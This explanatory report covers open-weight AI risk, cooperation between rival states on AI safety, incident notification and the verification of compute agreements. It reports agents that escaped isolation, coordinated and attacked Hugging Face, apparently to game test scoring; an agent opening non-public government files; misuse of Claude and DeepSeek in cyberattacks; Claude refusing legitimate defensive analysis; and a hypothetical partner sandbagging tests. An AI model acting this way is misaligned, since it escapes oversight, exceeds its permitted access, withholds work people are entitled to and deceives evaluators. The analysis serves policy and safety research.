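A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, is the best evidence so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model part of the work needed to produce a virus, with access to either leading AI models or only the internet. The main measure was how many completed the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group did, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

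These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. By a rough calculation, numbers this small are compatible with anything from a nine-point fall in the success rate to a six-point rise, which would nearly double it. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 made novices competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would still be serious.

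The other results weakly suggest such an effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though even that could be due to chance. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The study tested AI help in general and did not compare open-weight models with closed ones.

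OpenAI studied an open-weight model directly in 2025 by retraining GPT-OSS to be as dangerous as possible. Even that version did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had not rated as highly dangerous in biology or hacking. The retrained model did well on long written questions and on practical details that textbooks often leave out, but fell far short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

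On most of the biology tests, an open model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba already scored at or near the same level. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing what was possible.

This was an unusually direct attempt at the fourth step of the marginal-risk test, and other developers should copy the idea. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI for comparing its model with a baseline that keeps changing, which is the lenient-baseline problem, and for doing so under its own framework without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

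OpenAI's study and the trial also measured different things. Hong and colleagues' main result suggests that a model can score well on written questions and still help very little in the laboratory. Test scores alone may therefore overstate biological risk. The gap between test performance and real-world performance is smaller for hacking, because the model can carry out the attack itself.

### Can safeguards survive release?

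Publishing a model's weights would be much less risky if its safeguards lasted after release, but for most current models they don't. Özcan and colleagues report that people had published hundreds of versions of GPT-OSS without its safeguards by September 2025, and thousands of such versions of open models overall.

Some newer open-weight models have few safeguards against hacking for users to remove. GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks that Irregular asked it to carry out, although Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights to do extra safety work. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of the cyberattacks that British and American testers had it attempt.

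Filtering the training data looks more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without texts relevant to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data showed much less knowledge of those threats and did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

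The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The filtering withstood training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after a model's initial training had withstood. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when the team supplied it in a prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the internet, as most agents can.

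In December 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues tested another approach, which confines unwanted knowledge to one part of a model so that the developer can delete that part before release. Recovering the deleted knowledge took seven times as much retraining as with an earlier method of making models forget. The approach also works better than filtering when developers mislabel some of the dangerous texts. However, the tested models had only about 250 million parameters.

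Nobody knows how well either method works at the scale of a leading model. Kimi K3 is about 290 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models, and a larger model may reconstruct missing facts from related ones. The evidence supports using filtered data for biology now, since it seems to weaken other abilities only slightly and would make a novice's task harder, but it doesn't support treating a filtered frontier model as safe to publish.

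### Documented misuse

Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). In the best-known case, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations in September 2025. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that the model did 80–90% of the work and that a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic then closed the accounts and warned the targets.

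Cases like this are poor evidence that criminals prefer closed models, because misuse of an open model is much harder to detect. Suppose companies detect half of the attacks that use closed models, and investigators detect one in 20 of those that use open ones. If 100 attacks using closed models and ten using open models were detected, there would have been 200 attacks of each kind.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported their accounts. Anthropic was able to find them partly because it oversees the system on which Claude runs. If they had used an open-weight model, they might never have appeared in any count of misuse.

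Investigators have begun to trace attacks to models from developers that publish their weights. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports findings by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm that obtained scripts and logs from hackers linked to the Chinese government. One group used DeepSeek to write attack code. Another used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, against a Taiwanese company's email system, and a third used DeepSeek to map a company's network. TeamT5 says such groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, though that comparison can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

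TeamT5 had not recorded any attacks that used Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. If it is right about the expense, the most capable open model may not add the most risk, because a criminal who can't afford the hardware for it may find a weaker model with few safeguards more useful.

Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who connected a DeepSeek model to an agent program. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, the agent searched for known flaws and tried to exploit three of them on its own, but failed each time. The hacker stole some data by hand but did not take full control of any intended target. The investigators still found that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of the work.

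It is unclear whether the hackers in these cases ran DeepSeek on their own machines or used the company's online service. If they used the service, DeepSeek could have monitored them and closed their accounts, so the attacks would be better evidence about its supervision than about the danger of publishing weights. Other incidents are even harder to classify. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't identify the models.

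Defenders have used open-weight models too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack. Claude models, which are closed, misclassified the work as an attack and refused, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News. Vetted access to a closed model could have met the same need, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand.

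### What would settle the question

For biology, the most useful evidence would be a new randomised trial using 2026 models. It would need at least three groups: one with only the internet, one with a closed model and its normal safeguards, and one with an open-weight model without safeguards. The difference between the last two groups would measure what publishing the weights adds, which no trial has yet measured. The tasks would have to imitate the dangerous work using harmless materials.

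The trial would also have to be much larger. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Hong and colleagues had about 76 per group. A cheaper trial could use tasks that more people complete, such as growing cells, but it would provide less evidence about whether anyone could finish the whole sequence.

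Investigators of hacking cases need to record which model the attacker used, whether it ran on the attacker's own machines, and whether someone had removed its safeguards. They should start from a sample of victims or seized computers, not from the accounts that AI companies report, because companies will nearly always find more misuse of the models they can monitor. Even then, a count of attacks by model type would show only which models attackers chose, and some attackers could have done the same damage with another tool. Marginal risk would be clearest in cases where a criminal tried an attack with a closed model, failed because of its safeguards, and then succeeded with an open one.

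## Which safety knowledge rival states can share

Competing companies and governments hold much of this evidence. They could share some of it in ways that make both sides safer without helping either attack or overtake the other. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

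*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses this example and looks for equivalents in AI. Some American and Chinese scientists already work together. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

### Four risks of working with a rival

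Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of joint research. It could make AI more capable everywhere, including at dangerous tasks. It could help a rival catch up with the leader. It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid that researchers study as a target for AI cyberattacks. A hostile partner could also use the project to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor, or secret means of access, in shared software. The table shows how these risks apply to four areas of research.

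| Area | More capable AI? | Help for a rival? | Exposed secrets? | Chance to do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a training run used | Unlikely | Rarely, if both sides already know the claim | Yes, about chips and data centres | Yes, through a backdoor |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an incident | Hardly | Hardly | Avoidable | Not directly, but states can push standards that favour their own firms |
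| Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster | Possibly, since people can use it for other work | Less likely, since every partner gets the same tools | Yes, if it builds on national systems | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations, such as tests of hacking ability | Indirectly, by giving developers a target | Yes, through methods of drawing out a model's best performance | Yes, for hacking and weapons | Yes, if partners get access to models and test systems |

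Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification is a less obvious choice, because it could expose secrets and let in a backdoor. They rank it as safer mainly because it confirms a claim that both sides have already heard, while an evaluation uncovers something new. Partners can also develop the tools in public and pay outsiders to look for backdoors.

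This ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement, and the areas are broad. For example, a test for biased answers is safer to share than a chip design, even though the test belongs to a riskier area than verification, where chip designs might come up. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge such differences, and their four questions are more useful than the ranking for judging a particular item.

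### Sharing a protocol but not the questions

An evaluation protocol could require testers to record the model's version, the tools it had, the number of attempts and the definition of success. Following the protocol would not make a model more capable. The protocol also contains no secrets about anyone's defences and no software in which to hide a backdoor.

Sharing testing methods needs care, because methods that draw out a model's best performance can also improve it in ordinary use. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. Rivals could agree to report how much effort they put into these tests without listing their newest methods, though their results would then be harder to compare.

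A test set for dangerous abilities is risky to share. It might contain 200 questions, with answers, about making a virus spread more easily. A weapons programme could use the answers directly, and the choice of questions would show it which steps a government's experts consider hardest. A developer could use the scores to guide a model towards the dangerous ability. A dishonest partner could also train its model to fail the questions and then present it as safe.

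Rivals could still share how they built the test, how experts checked it and what a model scored. Each side could write its own questions to a common specification, then use harmless questions to check that both sides mark answers the same way. Early trials suggest that testers can run a model in a secure environment without revealing the test data, but both sides would have to trust that environment.

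### Safety research can also help a competitor

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known safety method that also improves a product. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A country that shared such a method with a rival would give away a commercial advantage.

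Even a safety method that leaves a model's abilities unchanged can help a rival, because a developer that can detect dangerous behaviour may feel confident enough to launch sooner. Sharing the method therefore speeds up a rival that would otherwise wait, but if the rival would launch anyway, everyone is better off when it can find dangerous behaviour first.

The usual reply is to decide item by item what to share. This works well for incident notices and reporting formats, which hardly improve a model. It works much less well for training methods, and a government that leads in AI has a fair reason to withhold some of them.

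### What Chinese and Western scientists have agreed

Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for joint work on verification. Bucknall and colleagues cite that call as one reason for studying verification. Although these scientists can't commit their governments, they can find out which subjects the other side is willing to discuss.

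The Singapore Consensus involves more people and goes into more technical detail. The first edition came from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries on 26 April 2025, and the second came from a meeting in May 2026 with people from 13 countries. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came mainly from universities and research institutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, and from a think tank under China's industry ministry. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed too. Neither edition identifies any contributor as coming from the US government's testing centre.

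Both editions of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identify "areas of mutual interest", where sharing helps everyone and gives little competitive advantage. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information because a crash makes people afraid of flying in general. Examples include risk thresholds and some kinds of verification. The 2026 edition emphasizes incidents more and calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI.

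The 2026 edition says that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often has "little to no competitive cost". That is reasonable for a format for reporting incidents, but the same agenda also calls for harder tests of AI systems' hacking ability, and sharing those could help an attacker. Neither edition requires anyone to share results, so wide agreement on what to study is only weak evidence that rivals will share what they find.

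### The International Network's joint tests

Governments have done more practical work through the International Network. Its ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) finds three published joint exercises.

| Date | Participants | Models | Subject |
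|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers and several languages |
| February 2025 | Nine members in the language tests, without the United States | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, with a separate exercise on cybersecurity |
| July 2025 | The same nine members | Anonymous models, open and closed | Agents: fraud and leaks in nine languages, and hacking |

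For the language tests, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. In Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, a model sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions, which an automatic check that looked only for a warning would miss.

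The July 2025 exercise gave agents tasks such as posting messages from a file that also contained a password. The institutes published the results alongside a meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger, closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller, open one about 23%. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model did something harmful, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly.

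The institutes disagreed about how to mark some results, such as whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, or whether unblocking a website is unsafe. Some annotators gave every result a pass or a fail, while others more often chose "not applicable". France also rewrote the instructions for the AI models that acted as judges. The original instructions required a judge to work out whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew.

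Those AI judges were not a good substitute for human markers, disagreeing with them in 15–41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually more lenient than the humans, but stricter in Mandarin. A government that relied on an AI judge could therefore be wrong about which languages have the weakest safeguards.

The hacking tests show why a protocol should specify the number of attempts. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models ten attempts at each task. On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the tasks, and the other did so on 57%. A single attempt at any of these tasks could have given either result. More attempts made the results more certain, but the benefit was small after about five. Seah and colleagues nevertheless report the main fraud and leak results from a single run for each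 model and language, so small differences between languages mean little.

These lessons about method are safe to share with a rival, and China can already read them because the Network published them. If a Chinese institute joined the Network, such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, it could check the Mandarin translations and run the same tests on Chinese models before release, but other members might then be less willing to discuss hacking results in private.

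CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the Network's members, meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, agreed to narrow its focus to the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The Network has also dropped "safety" from its name, as the American institute did earlier that year. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that a related American consortium of about 280 members dropped the word too but still has a group for chemical and biological security, so a new name doesn't necessarily mean that safety work has stopped.

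The lack of new joint tests is more worrying than the name. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no published exercise after July 2025. Britain and the United States did test Kimi K3 together in July 2026, without Kenya or the other members, which suggests smaller groups find such work easier.

### What an incident notice would need

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access.

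A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have helped only a little. Depending on when in August OpenAI found out, Australia would have heard between 7 and 37 days sooner. The rule would have done nothing about the weeks in which OpenAI didn't know. To warn Australia in time, a scheme would have had to require:

1. Regular checks. If developers had to review their agents' activity within a week and report within three days, Australia would have known by 28 June.
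2. Notice of unauthorised access even when nobody can yet show any damage.
3. A message to the government whose system the agent entered, as well as to the developer's own regulator.
4. Enough detail to act on, including the time, the files, the way in and whether any copies remain.
5. Coverage of agents in training and testing, not only of products on sale.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why the last requirement matters. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying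 to find out how the test was scored.

In this case the victim knew about the attack before the developer knew that its own agents were behind it. A notice scheme therefore also needs a way for victims to send times and network addresses to developers, who would have to search their records and reply. Other developers could use METR's findings to check whether their own isolated agents can communicate, without needing the details of any flaw that Hugging Face has yet to fix.

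A quick notice between rivals could prevent a serious misunderstanding. If an American company's agent opened files at a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have good reason to suspect spying. But a government could pass off real spying as an accident by an AI agent, so the ministry would want to see the agent's records. Those records might reveal how the model works and which files the agent had found. A first notice could leave out most of this and give only the name of the system and the time an agent entered it. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could carry such a notice.

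### Existing incident schemes

None of the main existing schemes would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

| Scheme | Who reports to whom | Deadline | The Australian case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident monitor | Nobody has to report; the monitor collects news stories | None | Would appear only after press coverage |
| OECD common reporting framework | Voluntary; offers 29 criteria for describing an incident | None | Could describe it, but nobody has to send it |
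| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to European authorities | 2–15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Might count as serious, but no duty to tell Australia |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers report critical safety incidents to a state office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Probably outside the definition, which focuses on injury and catastrophic risk |
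| New York's RAISE Act | Developers report safety incidents to the state | 72 hours | Not in force until January 2027 |

Governments could still use the OECD's framework as a common format for notices, but they would have to add a duty to send them. The Paris Call's signatories have promised early warning only in general terms.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had reasonably stable national arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential arrangements. Its contributors, who include Chinese companies and Western researchers, want incident reports to cross borders. The Atlantic Council also complains of inconsistent reporting and argues that governments can develop common standards without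 waiting for a wider political agreement.

In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents (*Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, Report, 2026). They want the registry to become public eventually. It would help developers learn from each other's mistakes, but the Australian government would have needed a private warning long before publication.

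A better model for such a warning is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster. It applies to accidents that could spread significant radiation across a border. The country where the accident happens must immediately tell states that might be affected what happened, when and where. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined, despite their rivalry, and none had to reveal how its weapons worked. An AI version could require equally little information in the first message, but governments would first have to require developers to look for incidents, because an agent that quietly opens a file may leave no sign that anyone abroad would notice. Radiation from Chernobyl, by contrast, set off alarms at a Swedish power station.

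## Whether an international agreement could be verified

A training run gives off no radiation that would reveal a violation to other governments, so they would have to establish where the world's AI chips are, what the chips are running, and whether developers tested the resulting models as they promised.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that every owner of a large cluster declares its chips and what it does with them. A government could then cheat in four ways:

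- It could give a false account of a training run.
- It could describe the run truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks the rules.
- It could run something undeclared on declared chips.
- It could build a data centre and not declare it.

Verification is only as good as the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95% of secret runs in declared data centres but only 20% of hidden data centres, a government that wants to cheat will build a hidden one and have an 80% chance of avoiding detection.

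### Finding the chips

A register would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the time it leaves the factory until it is destroyed. Factories are a good place to start, because TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this is enough to keep new chips under control for now, since governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't track.

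Chips already sold are harder to find. Of roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but it has located the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips would be among the last to be registered.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips use. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes mainly from one experiment with a computer program.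 The program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, though intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records have similar limits. Steady power use day and night distinguishes a cluster from an office, but not from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine. A government could also run a hidden data centre from its own power plant, which would keep it out of the utility's records.

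### Checking what the chips run

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips and look for hidden rooms, but they can't see what the chips are computing. A model for designing medicines and a model for designing pathogens may train on identical hardware. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for developers to prove what they had trained:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. It stores a hash of the copy, which is a short code that works like a fingerprint.
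2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and the weights at intermediate stages.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The developer produces a transcript to match each hash. Testers repeat parts of the training to confirm that it leads to those weights.

Inspectors can catch large training runs much more easily than small ones. If a run uses 10% of an owner's chips, inspecting 22 chips at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one used in the run. If the run uses 0.1% of the chips, inspectors need to check about 2,300 for the same chance.

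Shavit calculates that 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching an owner of 100,000 H100 chips within a month of completing a training run of about 10²⁶ operations. Catching a run the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,000 inspections a year. He estimates that 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ operations. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

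The scheme is still a research proposal. A developer might forge a transcript, and repeating a training run doesn't give exactly the same weights, so testers would have to decide how large a difference is suspicious. Many older chips lack the security features the scheme needs. There is also no reliable way yet to distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling. Until there is, inspectors would have to exempt some chips that do other work, and a developer hiding a training run could claim the same exemption.

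Chip makers could build stronger checks into the chips themselves. Nvidia already offers a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other the data. A chip with similar features could sign a record of everything it ran.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government, and mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chips, so governments might have to replace them. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

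Devices beside the chips avoid some of these problems, because technicians can add them to existing data centres and both governments can examine them first. A network tap would record samples of the data passing between chips. A power meter would show whether the chips were using more power than the declared work requires. But the most thorough taps need changes to hardware that chip companies keep secret, and power readings are imprecise. In a data centre with 320,000 chips, a 10% margin of error could hide 32,000 of them.

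### Was the model tested as promised?

A developer might promise to test, before release, whether a model can help with biological weapons. A verifier would then have to confirm that the developer tested the same model that customers later use, and that the test was good enough to find the danger.

Checking that the model in use is the one that was tested is mainly a security problem. Testers can compare a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the weights in use, provided they trust the machine that produces the second hash. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests on secure chips with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

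It is harder to judge whether the test itself is adequate. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, so a developer could keep its promise and still release a dangerous model. A limit on computing power avoids this problem but is a much cruder rule.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A large secret project needs many people, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees meet verifiers regularly in private, with anonymity, rewards and limits on what employees may disclose. Verifiers could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies could recruit sources or intercept messages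 without the other government's cooperation.

These methods have a mixed record. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. But the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees in breach of a treaty that took effect in 1975. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. An AI agreement would need violations to be detected much sooner.

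A government running a secret project can also keep its team small, choose loyal people and watch them closely. As AI does more of the programming, such a project will need fewer people.

### What governments could use now

Governments already have satellites, and they could start whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think that, until researchers make substantial progress, a country that wanted to cheat could get around verification devices on or beside chips. The devices beside chips could probably be ready first, since secure chips would have to be newly designed and would take years to replace existing ones.

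*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, says verification of AI in data centres appears possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. They would need to install special hardware in data centres and build a shared facility that both sides trust to check the results. The report expects verification to be much harder for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where governments would resist detailed inspection.

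The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that perhaps 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI and that none of the main technologies is mature. A reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. The institute wants the United States to fund verification research before negotiations begin. Project Vela, the American programme for detecting nuclear explosions, is a good precedent because it started in 1959, four years before the test-ban treaty it helped to monitor.

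### Why a fixed limit becomes harder to enforce

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in practice, completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A 90-day run at the limit would therefore need about 32,000 chips. They would use around 32 megawatts, enough for satellites to find the site if nobody had tried to hide it.

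If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers can get the same result two years later with a ninth of the operations. They would then need about 3,600 chips, using less than 4 megawatts. This leaves governments with two unattractive choices:

- They can keep the limit at 10²⁶. Developers could then legally train the model that the agreement was meant to prevent.
- They can lower the limit to 1.1 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would then have to look for data centres that satellites can't reliably distinguish from ordinary buildings.

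Nobody knows how quickly this will happen, because estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. After two years, the same result would need about 9,800 chips if halving takes 14 months and about 1,200 if it takes five.

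Even without better algorithms, a violator could complete the original run with about 8,000 chips by taking a year. That is fewer than the 10,000 chips that satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten think a million chips may be unaccounted for. If one government controlled them all, it could complete about 30 such runs in 90 days.

How easily a limit on training runs could be enforced also depends on how high it is. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest is in MIRI's draft treaty. A run at that limit would need only about 320 chips for 90 days, while a run at the highest limit would need about 320,000. A cap near the frontier would restrict developers much less, but inspectors would have a far better chance of enforcing it. Under MIRI's cap, they would depend heavily on the register and on people willing to talk.

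### How AI compares with nuclear and chemical weapons

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How visible is the material? | Inspectors can weigh it and detect its radiation | Many ingredients have ordinary uses, but samples can reveal banned agents | Large clusters are visible; weights are not, and legal and illegal training look alike |
| How intrusive is inspection? | Measurements, seals and cameras at declared sites, with wider access in some countries | Visits to military and commercial plants, and a right to demand short-notice inspections elsewhere | Probably access to chips and confidential checks of code, data and weights |
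| How long did it take to build? | The IAEA dates from 1957, but stronger powers to find hidden sites came in 1997 | Detailed negotiations began in 1980 and inspections in 1997 | Research grew quickly after 2023; no inspectorate exists |

Nuclear inspectors can settle some questions with physical measurements that have no counterpart in AI, since a radiation detector can't distinguish two training runs on the same chips. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 1987 treaty that required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could distinguish them by measuring neutrons.

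Chemical weapons are closer to AI, because the same equipment and ingredients can make either a pesticide or a nerve agent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares controlling AI chips to controlling those ingredients. It also points out that requiring cloud companies to know who their customers are, as banks must, wouldn't cover a government that uses its own chips.

Both inspection systems have missed undeclared activity. In the 1980s the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared sites while Iraq worked secretly on a nuclear bomb, and inspectors discovered the full programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In September 2017 chemical weapons inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later an attacker used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

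Negotiators had decades to improve the systems for verifying nuclear and chemical weapons agreements because the amount of plutonium or nerve agent needed for a weapon changed little. Negotiators of an AI agreement may not have that time. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient every year for a decade, a result that needs 32,000 chips today would need about one.

### Would catching large breaches be enough?

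A government could get around even a well-designed system in several ways. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government actively conceals them, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. The number of chips needed for our run of 10²⁶ operations would fall comfortably within that range. A government could also steal the weights of a model that a rival had trained legally. Shavit acknowledges that his system wouldn't detect the theft, because it monitors training. Verification would therefore have to come with much better protection for weights.

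Protecting commercial and military secrets is a harder problem. A monitor who checks the size of a training run may learn how quickly a country can assemble its chips, which data centres do military work and how a leading company trains its models. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that better AI makes this worse, because analysts can extract more from data that looks harmless. If governments restrict the data to protect their secrets, they leave more doubt about compliance.

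Disagreements about verification can stop a treaty. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year didn't cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

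Supporters reply that verification doesn't have to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, said in the 1980s that verification was effective if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By this standard, an AI agreement could be effective even if some chips stayed hidden, as long as a government that broke it on a large scale would probably be caught before gaining much. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that people have time to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread. They don't expect it to stop any particular capability forever.

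This standard is reasonable, but "in time" is demanding. If the combined methods have a 20% chance of exposing a secret project each month, they have a 93% chance of finding one that takes a year but only a 49% chance of finding one that takes three months. A government could shorten a project from a year to three months by using four times as many hidden chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar problem in a mathematical model of a pause. As computing power grows, a secret project can reach the frontier frozen by the pause sooner, which leaves other countries less time to respond.

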